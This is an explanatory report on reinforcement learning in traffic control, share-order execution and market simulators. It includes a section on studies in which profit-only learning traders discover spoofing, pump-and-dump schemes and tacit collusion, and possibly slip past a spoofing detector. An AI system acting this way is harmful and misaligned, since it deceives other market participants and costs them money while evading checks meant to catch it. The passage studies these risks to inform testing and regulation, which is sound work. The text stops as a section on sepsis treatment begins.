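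Jang and colleagues included the two thresholds among the policy's inputs and penalised it whenever the filter intervened. They did this to discourage the policy from relying on a fallback, a problem Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned of.

On the road, Nissan's cruise control kept the distance to the car ahead, while a human driver steered and supervised. The software limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. At an average of 40 mph, it reduced an output of 60 mph to 45 mph. The team added this rule after drivers commented on the ride, so it served comfort as well as safety.

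### From simulation to a hundred cars

Before the test, the team compared candidate policies in three kinds of simulated traffic, with 4% of cars equipped. They chose a combination of two policies, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. The low-speed policy saved the most fuel in congestion, but on an open road it slowed traffic by 28% or more.

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon, no equipped cars | Miles per gallon, chosen policy | Fuel saved per mile | Change in average speed |
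|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 3% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0 to 49.2 | 17% to 23% | −2% |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | None | None |

The ranges come from two versions of the Speed Planner. An alternative controller that did not use RL saved up to 5% in the bottleneck, more than the chosen policy, but no more than 15% in the wave. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes another simulation, which modelled individual vehicles and helped the consortium evaluate traffic for the experiment.

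The team had already driven four cars on I-24 with an earlier learned controller. Before the full test, they checked that the software installed in the Nissans gave the same outputs as the original network, then went on test drives with a laptop connected. These drives exposed many bugs. For example, the policy was meant to work only westbound, but in stopped traffic small GPS errors could make a westbound car appear to be going east.

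During the test week, a few development cars tried out changes before the main fleet used them.

| November 2022 | Main fleet | Development cars | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | Over 80 cars on standard cruise control | 5 | Planner sent only default values; speed setting went to 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday 15 | None, because of bad weather | 8 | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 | Over 80 cars on the learned policy | 10 | Direction errors; planner offline for about 10 minutes |
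| Thursday 17 | Over 80 cars on the learned policy | 10 | Planner slow or unresponsive |
| Friday 18 | 100 cars on the learned policy | None | None listed |

The car's own cruise control still monitored the distance ahead, which mattered when the speed was set to 59 mph in a stationary queue. Because of the faults, the full fleet ran the learned policy without a listed problem on only one morning.

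### What the cameras recorded

The consortium chose this road partly because I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles, tracks every vehicle that passes. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) explains that closed test courses can only partly reproduce traffic with ordinary drivers.

The cameras could not show what traffic would have done without the equipped cars. The main fleet did not drive on Tuesday, but the weather was bad that day, and Jang and colleagues considered comparisons between days unreliable anyway. They therefore compared vehicles close behind an equipped car with vehicles further back. Those close behind had steadier speeds and burned less fuel per second. The team also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic on Friday, using the determinant of their covariance matrix. It was 10.2 within 300 metres of an equipped car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.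 The square roots of these values correspond to areas on a plot of speed against acceleration, and the area was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

This pattern is consistent with the cars damping waves, but it has other possible causes. Vehicles close behind an equipped car were also slower on average. A car that burns 5% less fuel per second while driving 5% slower uses the same amount per mile, so the fuel result does not show that vehicles used less fuel per mile. Equipped cars may also have been more common at times or in lanes where traffic was already slower and steadier. Randomly switching the policy on and off in short blocks would have removed much of this bias, as alternating days did in the BCOOLER cooling trials.

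There were also few equipped cars. They account for about 1% of the whole week's data points, although their share was higher between 7 and 9 a.m., the hours the team analysed. The simulations had assumed 4% or 5%. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) suggested that one equipped car could influence up to 20 around it, but the consortium had not yet analysed its data.

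It is also unclear whether the smoothing required RL. The same experiment included hand-designed controllers, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car using such a controller in one of four lanes reduced speed oscillations in the surrounding traffic.

### How much fuel smoothing could save

In 2024, Jang and colleagues gave no percentage for fuel saved on the road. In a table of earlier research, Ji and colleagues list savings of 35% in simulation and 12% to 16% in the field for the 2025 journal version of the study, but they don't explain how either figure was obtained. If both are right, the field saving was less than half the simulated one. But the field test had no control group, so its figure is hard to accept without more detail, and the two figures may not describe the same traffic.

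Ji and colleagues also estimated how much smoother driving could cut emissions. They reconstructed over 500,000 journeys from speeds measured by cameras on I-24 on 40 weekday mornings in 2024. For each journey, they calculated a smoother one with the same start, finish and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a set distance behind it. They then used a standard US government model to estimate the emissions of both journeys.

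With the gap limited to 0.1 miles (160 metres), passenger cars emitted 10% to 14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and in this model their fuel use fell by the same percentage. A 32-metre limit reduced emissions by 6% to 11%. On the worst day, when an incident closed several lanes, the average reduction was only 2.5%, because no reasonable gap can absorb a long, deep slowdown.

These estimates assume perfect knowledge of the traffic ahead, which no real controller has, but they exclude any benefit to the drivers behind the smoothed car. A field saving of 12% to 16% would be about as much as a car with perfect foresight could save for itself, so it is plausible across all traffic only if the drivers behind also benefited substantially. Ji and colleagues mention further field experiments in autumn 2025 but give no results.

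Heavy trucks could save far more, about 26% to 32% at the same limit, and their drivers are usually well trained. But a policy trained around one Nissan model's cruise control might not suit a loaded truck, which takes longer to speed up and slow down. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) addresses these differences by varying a simulated vehicle's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip. Like the CIRCLES simulator, it places the learning vehicle behind a vehicle that replays recorded speeds.

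## Executing large share orders

A bad trade loses money immediately, often a client's, though it injures nobody and breaks no machine. A pension fund reducing its holding in a company might tell a broker to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. The broker's execution algorithm then decides how to split the order, when to send each part and what price to ask. The task looks well suited to RL because exchanges record every order and the average price per share is an easy score, but the records do not show how other traders would have responded to different orders.

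### How an order moves the price

On most exchanges, offers to buy and sell wait in a limit order book. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and waits until someone takes the other side. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest any seller will take is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

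*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example order book in which buyers bid $585.33 a share for 18 shares, $585.32 for another 18 and $585.10 for 150. A market order to sell 100 shares would fill the first two bids and 64 shares of the third. The seller would receive an average of $585.18 a share, and the highest bid would fall by 23 cents.

This effect of a trader's own orders on the price is called market impact. Other traders who notice heavy selling may add to it by selling too or canceling their offers to buy. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, call the effect of the trader's own orders direct impact and the effect of other traders' reactions indirect impact.

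Suppose each share sold lowers the price by one millionth of a dollar. Selling 100,000 shares at once lowers it by 10 cents, and if every share sells at the lower price, the seller loses $10,000. Selling ten slices of 10,000 shares lowers the price by one cent each time. If the price recovers fully between slices, each slice costs $100 and the whole order costs $1,000. In general, selling Q shares in n equal slices costs kQ²/n, where k is the price drop per share sold.

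If the price does not recover at all, the first slice sells one cent below the starting price, the second two cents below and the tenth ten cents below, for a total cost of $5,500. How much a trader gains by waiting therefore depends on how far and how fast the price recovers. Waiting is also risky, because the price may fall for reasons unrelated to the order. A ten-cent fall when half the shares are still unsold costs $5,000.

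A learner that explores in the real market pays for these differences. Under full recovery, selling the order as a single block costs $9,000 more than selling it in ten slices. A learner that made this mistake in one order out of 20 would lose about $20 million over 45,000 orders, and 45,000 orders is a modest amount of experience for an RL algorithm.

Impact in real markets is not linear. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give the usual empirical rule, the square-root law:

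impact = σ · Y · (Q/V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price moves), Q the size of the order, V the number of shares traded that day and Y a constant of about 0.5. If volatility is 2% and the order is 1% of the day's volume, the price moves by 0.1%. An order four times as large moves it only twice as far. After the trader stops, the impact typically shrinks to two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the period over which the order was executed, and to about half after ten times that period. Real prices recover partly, so they fall between the two cases in the example.

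### Learning from 18 months of NASDAQ orders

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) reported the first large test of RL on this problem. The test used 18 months of order-book records for Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia, timestamped in milliseconds, with 12 months for training and six for testing. The task was to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes.

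The state always included the time left and the number of shares left. Some versions added market variables, such as the spread and the cost of selling everything immediately. At each of four or eight decision points, the policy chose one limit price, relative to the current ask, for all the remaining shares. At the deadline, a market order sold whatever was left at any available price. The score was the trading cost, measured as the shortfall from the midpoint between bid and ask at the start.

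The program learned backwards from the deadline. It first worked out the cost of each possible price at the last decision point, then used those costs to evaluate the point before, and so on. Each estimate was a running average:

c(x, a) ← n/(n+1) · c(x, a) + 1/(n+1) · [immediate cost + lowest cost from y]

where c(x, a) is the estimated cost of choosing price a in state x, y is the state that follows and n is the number of times the program has already tried a in x.

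The program tried every price in every state without losing money, because it trained on recorded order books. An order book lists the offers that an untried order would have met, whereas a cooling plant's logs don't include the effects of untried fan speeds. Nevmyvaka and colleagues also assumed during training that their orders did not affect what happened next in the market. This let them reuse each recorded moment many times, for example once as if 10,000 shares were left with two minutes to go and again as if 2,500 were left with 30 seconds to go. Even before this reuse, a year of records yielded about 45,000 two-minute episodes.

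The baseline for the learned policies was "submit and leave", which places the whole order at one well-chosen price, waits, and sells the remainder at the deadline. Policies that used only the time and the shares left as inputs cut trading costs by 27% to 36%. They learned to set lower prices as time ran out, especially with many shares still to sell. Adding the spread, the cost of selling immediately and the direction of recent trades as inputs saved about another 13%. The best policies roughly halved the trading costs of submit and leave.

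Some of this gain may come from being able to change the price along the way, which submit and leave does not allow. A hand-written rule that lowered its price towards the deadline would have been a stronger baseline. The market variables were less useful than one might expect. The imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders predicted trading costs, but the best price was the same whatever the imbalance, so including it saved only 0.13%.

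### Why a replayed market recovers too easily

When Nevmyvaka and colleagues tested the policies, they accounted for the effects of each policy's own trades on the order book, removing any offer it used up. But the other orders still came from the historical record, so they didn't respond to the policy's trades. Cheridito and Weiss point out that historical data can reveal direct impact but not indirect impact, which comes from other traders' reactions. This omission may matter little for orders of a few thousand shares in heavily traded stocks, but it matters more for an order large enough for other traders to notice.

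Balch and colleagues replayed an hour of real orders and inserted a single market order twice the size of the best offer, repeating this 100 times for buying and 100 times for selling. The price jumped and then drifted back towards the level it would have had without the inserted order, because the recorded orders did not change in response.

They then built an artificial market with 100 simulated traders. Each trader bought or sold at random but set its prices using its own estimate of the share's value and its current holdings. They ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without. This time the price settled at a new level, because the large order had changed the traders' holdings and the prices they saw, and so changed how they behaved.

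Nobody can run the same real market both with and without an order, so a trader never sees what the price would have done without it. A broker could estimate the average effect by varying its orders at random, but every trial would cost it money. Balch and colleagues thought the lasting impact in their simulation was closer to existing models, though they did not claim that either simulation or replay was definitely better. Their simulated traders were crude, and their replay covered a single hour.

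An RL policy trained on a market replay, where the market recovers too easily after each trade, may learn that splitting an order into smaller trades costs $1,000 when the real cost is nearer $5,500. It can also learn to exploit price patterns that would have disappeared if other traders had noticed its trades.

### Markets made of simulated traders

Balch and colleagues ran their artificial market in ABIDES, an open simulator in which an exchange program matches orders from other programs that act as traders. Byrd and Hybinette (2019) report in *ABIDES* that it can handle tens of thousands of traders, with realistic network delays and messages modelled on NASDAQ's. Trading firms had their own simulators, but no detailed simulator was widely available to outside researchers.

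Cheridito and Weiss trained an RL policy in a similar simulated market. Some traders sent random orders, others reacted to imbalances in the order book, and one was trying to buy or sell a large position. The policy could divide its shares more finely than the 2006 version. With five lots left, for example, it might sell two immediately and offer one at each of three higher prices. A large sell order waiting in the book was now a risk, because the reacting traders could see it and sell first.

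In these markets, the policy did better than submit and leave and better than a standard method that offers equal slices at regular intervals. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the other traders react, and the policy may do badly against real traders who react differently.

Queue-reactive simulators generate orders at rates that depend on how many orders are already waiting at each price, without modelling individual traders. Researchers can estimate these rates from market data. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) uses such a simulator because it was unclear what RL could learn about execution once the market responded to the learner's orders. The simulated response may be too weak, however. In a queue-reactive model that Nigmatulin and colleagues fitted to shares of the chipmaker AMD, orders had less than a fifth of their real market impact.

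### Learned simulators and the size of impact

The newest simulators are neural networks trained on real order streams. They predict the next message to the exchange, such as a new order or a cancellation, just as a language model predicts the next word. A conventional matching program then carries out each message.

Developers usually judge these models by how closely the generated data resembles real data. LOB-Bench, an earlier benchmark, compares their spreads, volumes and waiting times. A simulator can do well on such a test and still respond wrongly to a large order. For example, a replay of historical data has perfectly realistic order flow but cannot react to new orders.

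Nigmatulin and colleagues therefore tested the reaction itself. They gave each of five neural models a stretch of real market data, then inserted 100 small orders, spaced to make up 10% of all market orders. They did this once with only buy orders and once with only sell orders, and averaged the two effects to remove price drift unrelated to the inserted orders. In a separate test, they inserted ten orders, stopped, and checked whether the price recovered.

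They also ran a blind version, in which the matching program filled the inserted orders but the neural network did not receive them. Any impact in this version came only from using up offers in the book. When the network did receive the orders, the impact was at least three times as large for every model and stock, so the models had learned to react somewhat to other people's trades without being explicitly trained to.

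The reaction was the wrong size and shape. These are the results for AMD:

| Model | Exponent β | Amplitude Y | Impact left at the end, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | two-thirds, later about half |
| S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.2 | 119% |
| S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.0 | 115% |
| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 116% |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.4 | 136% |
| GDN | 0.90 | 8.6 | 88% |

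The models' price impact was 4 to 17 times too large. In four of the models, the price kept moving in the same direction after the orders had stopped. In the fifth, GDN, the price fell back, but this is weak evidence of recovery because GDN's prices also drifted strongly when no orders were inserted. The other four stocks showed the same pattern. The impact was most exaggerated for the games company Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks missing from the training data, at 12 to 50 times too large. Models with good LOB-Bench scores did not reliably produce realistic impact.

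A policy trained in such a market would learn to hurry, the opposite of what it would learn from a replay. If the price never recovers, pausing between slices has no benefit and exposes the trader to more risk. In a real market, the policy would lose the savings that come from waiting. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that today's models are unsuitable for training execution policies.

Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the models' contexts are too short. Most of the models had 500 messages of context, whereas the 100 inserted orders were spread over about 40,000 messages for AMD. A model is unlikely to return to the price from before the selling began if that price is no longer in its context. But the two versions with 4,000 messages of context did no better, and nobody has yet tested a model whose context covers a whole order. The benchmark also covers only one trading speed and one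 month on one exchange. Two earlier tests of learned simulators, including MarS, found roughly the right square-root shape, Nigmatulin and colleagues note, but neither test separated other traders' reactions from the mechanical effect of using up offers.

### Execution systems at banks

Some banks say they already use machine learning to execute share orders. JPMorgan introduced LOXM in Europe in 2017 and said it had learned from billions of real and simulated trades. The Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden in 2020 and described it as deep reinforcement learning that adapts to live market conditions. Both accounts come from the banks, which sell these products to clients. To check whether either system saves money, an outsider would need results from orders assigned at random to the learned system and to a conventional one. It would also matter whether the system explores on clients' orders,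 since the clients would pay for the trials.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists no live trading system, but this is weak evidence about what banks do because the survey leaves share execution to other reviews. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading but doesn't say how much of that AI is RL.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

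An ordinary software error at the American broker Knight Capital shows how much an automated trader can lose on a live market. On 1 August 2012, the firm's program sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. The SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, put the eventual loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

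Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing software, and a 2005 code change had made that function defective. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some incoming orders triggered the old function. It could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News.

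An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and its financial limits could not stop orders that took the whole firm over its capital threshold.

The loss was about 51,000 times the $9,000 mistake in the earlier example. No learning was involved, but a badly built learner could fail in the same way by rapidly repeating one losing action. A trading system that explores therefore needs limits on its total activity as well as on each order.

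### Testing rules and automatic limits

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must check that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the algorithm's use. Firms therefore cannot train a policy from scratch in the live market.

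Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must also set limits on the price, value and number of its orders and on the positions it can build up. Software must block orders with extreme prices or sizes and cap the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch a strategy off until a staff member turns it back on. The firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

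ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, explains how supervisors should apply these rules. It followed a review of firms' controls that regulators began after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. The briefing states that limits on each small order are not enough, a point that closely fits the Knight case. Firms should also check that the small orders do not add up to more than the original one, so that a looping algorithm cannot keep trading.

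The American rule predates Knight's failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule focuses on limits and supervision and, unlike the EU regulation, does not prescribe a separate test environment. The SEC nevertheless brought its first case under the rule against Knight, for poor testing and installation of code, among other failings. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

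Neither set of rules mentions RL or forbids exploration. A firm could test a fixed policy that occasionally tries a different price, then let it trade within its limits. A policy that keeps learning is harder to use under these rules, because EU firms must test again after every substantial update. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A broker that retrained its execution policy every day, as the BCOOLER team did with its cooling controller, would have to decide each day whether the new version needed testing before it could trade.

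The automatic limits are also much better at stopping disasters than waste. A policy that gets one cent too little per share would probably pass every check, but on 100,000 shares a day it would cost the client about $250,000 a year.

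## Manipulation and collusion by learning traders

Limits on orders and positions can stop a runaway algorithm, but a learner could stay within them and still profit by deceiving other traders or by avoiding competition with them. Nobody has to program it to do this, because it tries many actions and some happen to move prices or influence rivals in its favour. A reward that counts only profit makes the learner repeat those actions, regardless of how it made the money or who lost it.

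### A learner that discovers spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. A trader who owns shares might post large buy orders just below the best bid, wait for others to raise their bids, then sell the shares and cancel the orders.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used RL to model what encourages traders to spoof. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a learner rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing by itself. The learner traded in a simulated market with 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of the share's value and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the waiting orders.

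The learner used Q-learning, a simple RL method that keeps a table of the estimated return Q from each action a in each state s. After every action, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, max Q(s′, a′) the highest estimate in that state and α the learning rate, which sets how much weight the newest result gets. The learner could buy immediately, post a buy order below the market price, sell, cancel or do nothing. Only certain sequences of these actions amount to spoofing, so Byrd trained a neural network to recognise them from the behaviour of a hand-written spoofing program. The network's output ranges from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

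After ten simulated days of training, the learner was spoofing. The table compares it with a version that could not post or cancel waiting orders, and with two attempts to stop the spoofing. The combined losses are calculated from the averages Byrd reports for each type of trader.

| Version of the learner | Its average daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten fast traders | Spoofing reading |
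|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot post or cancel waiting orders | $405 | $14,000 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | $7.0 million | 0.76 |
| Profit reduced when the reading is high | $19,987 | $786,000 | 0.07 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | $768,000 | 0.04 |

The unrestricted learner gained less than 1% of what the fast traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the other 1,000 traders.

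Byrd concludes that the two remedies let the learner profit without spoofing. The readings support this, but the fast traders still lost more than 50 times as much to the learner as to its restricted version. The learner may have found a milder trick that the network did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour the network detects.

A learner's willingness to spoof may also depend on its other incentives. In a mathematical model, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that the learning algorithm spoofs more often as a market maker becomes more tolerant of the risk of holding unsold stock. (A market maker is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell.)

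### Pumping up the price

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested a different scheme, pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys to raise the price and then sells at the higher price. In their simulator, an order for v shares permanently moves the price by θv^δ, where θ is a constant and δ = 0.1. Twenty purchases of one share raise the price by 20θ, while a single sale of 20 shares lowers it by only 1.35θ. An extra cost that rises with the square of the order size limits how much a trader can gain from this difference.

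The learner had to end each 21-step episode with no shares. At first it bought and sold haphazardly. After 500 episodes, or 10,500 decisions, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. It made a profit at moderate volatility without being told the formula. When volatility was more than five times as high, a level the team had estimated from Microsoft shares, no method made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of the formula.

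The formula also makes manipulation easier. In real markets, an order's price impact grows roughly with the square root of its size and partly fades, and other traders may notice the manipulation. The learner may therefore have exploited a weakness of the simulator that real markets do not share.

### Pricing algorithms that punish undercutting

Unlike manipulation, collusion requires at least two learners. The best-known experiment concerns shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning algorithms sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period, both algorithms chose one of 15 prices, seeing only the two prices from the period before. They had no information about demand and no way to communicate. They chose at random at first and explored gradually less over time.

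The team ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the profit gain as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit after learning, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. Δ was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration rate. In real shops, customers would have paid for this gain.

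High prices alone do not prove collusion, because an algorithm might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To tell the two apart, the team forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

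An example shows why the threat works. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period at the high price and 6 in a price war, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 for one period, an immediate gain of 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, a price war lasting two periods costs 4 × (0.95 + 0.90), or 7.4, so undercutting does not pay. With a discount factor of 0.35, even an endless price war costs only 2.2. In the experiment, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from 85% to 16%. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival for undercutting.

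### Two routes to collusion among traders

Traders with private information face a similar choice. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 400 shares. The price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $1,600. If each buys only 300, the price rises by $6 and each earns $1,800. But a trader who buys 450 while the other buys 300 earns $2,025 and leaves the other with $1,350. Buying less is therefore more profitable only if both traders do it. When they do, the price ends up $6 below the true value instead of $4, so everyone else trades at a less accurate price.

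Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with two Q-learning traders. Every period, the two traded a new short-lived asset whose value only they knew. The market also had traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news and bought more when the price was low, and a market maker that repeatedly used past data to re-estimate how to set prices. The Q-learning traders came to trade with restraint in two different ways.

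In the first, the learners sustained collusion by learning to threaten retaliation against aggressive trading. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, they could tell from the last price whether someone had traded too aggressively. They captured about 75% of the possible gain from collusion and earned roughly 10% more than they would have by competing. To test for punishment, the team added an unexpected random order that moved the price. The learners ignored a tiny order but reacted to larger ones by trading aggressively for about two periods, even though neither had done so first. When the team removed the last price from what the learners observed, the extra profit disappeared.

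In the second, heavy random trading made prices too noisy for threats to work, but the learners still earned more than competitive profits because they shared a mistake. A large order sometimes lost a lot of money because random traders happened to buy at the same time. The learner then lowered its estimate for large orders and avoided them, so it rarely corrected the estimate. Lucky results caused less lasting error, because the learner repeated those orders until the average came down. Both learners therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them both.

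More early exploration would not necessarily have prevented this. Through random exploration alone, the traders tried each order size about 133,000 times on average for each asset value. But with a learning rate of 0.01, half the weight in an estimate comes from the last 69 updates, so a run of unlucky results can outweigh a long history of earlier ones once exploration has faded.

Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning that orders moved prices more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but that learners trained on similar data may make the same errors.

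Market makers may also learn to avoid competition. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong found that competing market makers trained with RL kept the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level, which would make every trade more expensive for their customers.

### Could it happen in a real market?

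One objection is that the learning takes too long. At typical settings, the pricing algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, and the trading algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion. Dou and colleagues compare their short-lived assets to options close to expiry. If one such option expired each trading day, 20 million periods would take almost 80,000 years.

Firms can shorten learning in the real market by training in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But the collusion an algorithm learns depends on the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Newer algorithms also learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that they could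 reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, although the learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

The results might also depend on using near-identical algorithms in a simple market. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and to between 70% and 80% when demand varied at random. When a firm entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60% and punishments became mild. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular setting, but all the competitors used Q-learning, and the team acknowledged that coordination might be harder between different kinds of algorithm. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, adds that some earlier results did not hold when noise was added and that more exploration might make collusion less stable. The trading experiment partly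 supports this, since noise eliminated the threats but not the high profits.

The second route may not be collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, as Dou and colleagues accept, because it involves no punishment. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either route collusion when there is no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, and other investors are worse off whatever the cause. The difference between the routes matters more for how long the behaviour would last, because a rival with a better algorithm could profit by trading more aggressively against two overcautious learners, but this would be less attractive against learners that punish aggression.

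Evidence from real markets is scarce, partly because firms rarely disclose their software. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of sellers had automated their pricing by 2015, but automated pricing need not involve RL. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes another problem with some research on algorithmic pricing. If firms adopt a better pricing model at the same time as a learning algorithm, either could have caused a rise in prices.

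In 2020, the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, one with a record $920 million settlement. Byrd does not link any of them to RL. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved an RL-based order type on the Nasdaq exchange, but this is not evidence that RL has led to manipulation or collusion there.

### What a test market needs

A simulator can reveal manipulation before an algorithm trades with real money, but only if the simulated traders respond to its orders. In a replay of old orders, fake bids mislead nobody, so a learner gains nothing by spoofing, and a policy that would spoof in a live market could pass the test. Byrd's experiment exposed spoofing because the simulated traders did respond, but they never learned from their losses. Real firms losing millions of dollars a day would change their strategy or stop trading, so the simulation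 probably overstates how long spoofing would stay profitable.

A test for collusion must include other learning algorithms, because fixed strategies cannot learn to hold back or to punish the algorithm being tested. The test must also run long enough for new partners to adapt, since the rematched pricing algorithms colluded little at first. Forcing one algorithm to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, can then help distinguish a learned threat of punishment from a failure to compete.

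A single firm can't run this test properly because it doesn't have its competitors' algorithms. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the algorithms of firms they suspect and run them in a replica of the market, which was never possible with human managers.

### Laws that depend on intent

Byrd explains that the US ban on spoofing covers only orders that a trader means to cancel before anyone can fill them. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that a firm whose algorithm learned to spoof by accident might not be breaking the ban. Competition law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, applies to financial markets. But Dou and colleagues say that enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their learning traders showed neither.

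The OECD in 2021 and the Dutch markets regulator AFM in 2023 expressed concern that algorithms could learn to manipulate markets. ESMA's 2026 briefing deals with learning systems through testing, which can reveal harmful behaviour without proof of the firm's intent.

Testing could also affect liability. A firm that saw its algorithm spoof in a simulator and released it anyway would struggle to claim that the spoofing was unintended. But if the law punishes only intentional manipulation, a firm may choose not to test, so the tests need to be compulsory.

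## Treating sepsis in intensive care

No simulator reliably predicts how a particular sepsis patient will respond to a drug, and a bad dose can kill. Researchers have therefore tried to learn better treatment policies from hospital records with reinforcement learning. Several of these policies look better than doctors' own decisions when assessed on such records, but it is very hard to tell from the records whether patients would do better if doctors followed the policies.

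### Fluids and blood-pressure drugs

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It affects more than 1.7 million American adults a year and is the leading cause of death in US hospitals, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after treatment with fluids.

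Besides treating the infection, doctors raise blood pressure in two main ways. They give intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, such as noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which narrow the blood vessels and work almost at once. The usual target is a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 millimetres of mercury.

Doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors over hours or days, and each dose affects what the patient needs next. Surplus fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs later, and too much vasopressor can also do lasting harm. A dose that restores blood pressure now may therefore lower the patient's chance of surviving the month. Guidelines leave many of these dosing decisions to doctors, and practice varies widely. Reinforcement learning looks well suited to the problem because it is designed for sequences of decisions with delayed rewards.

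### How far doctors may experiment

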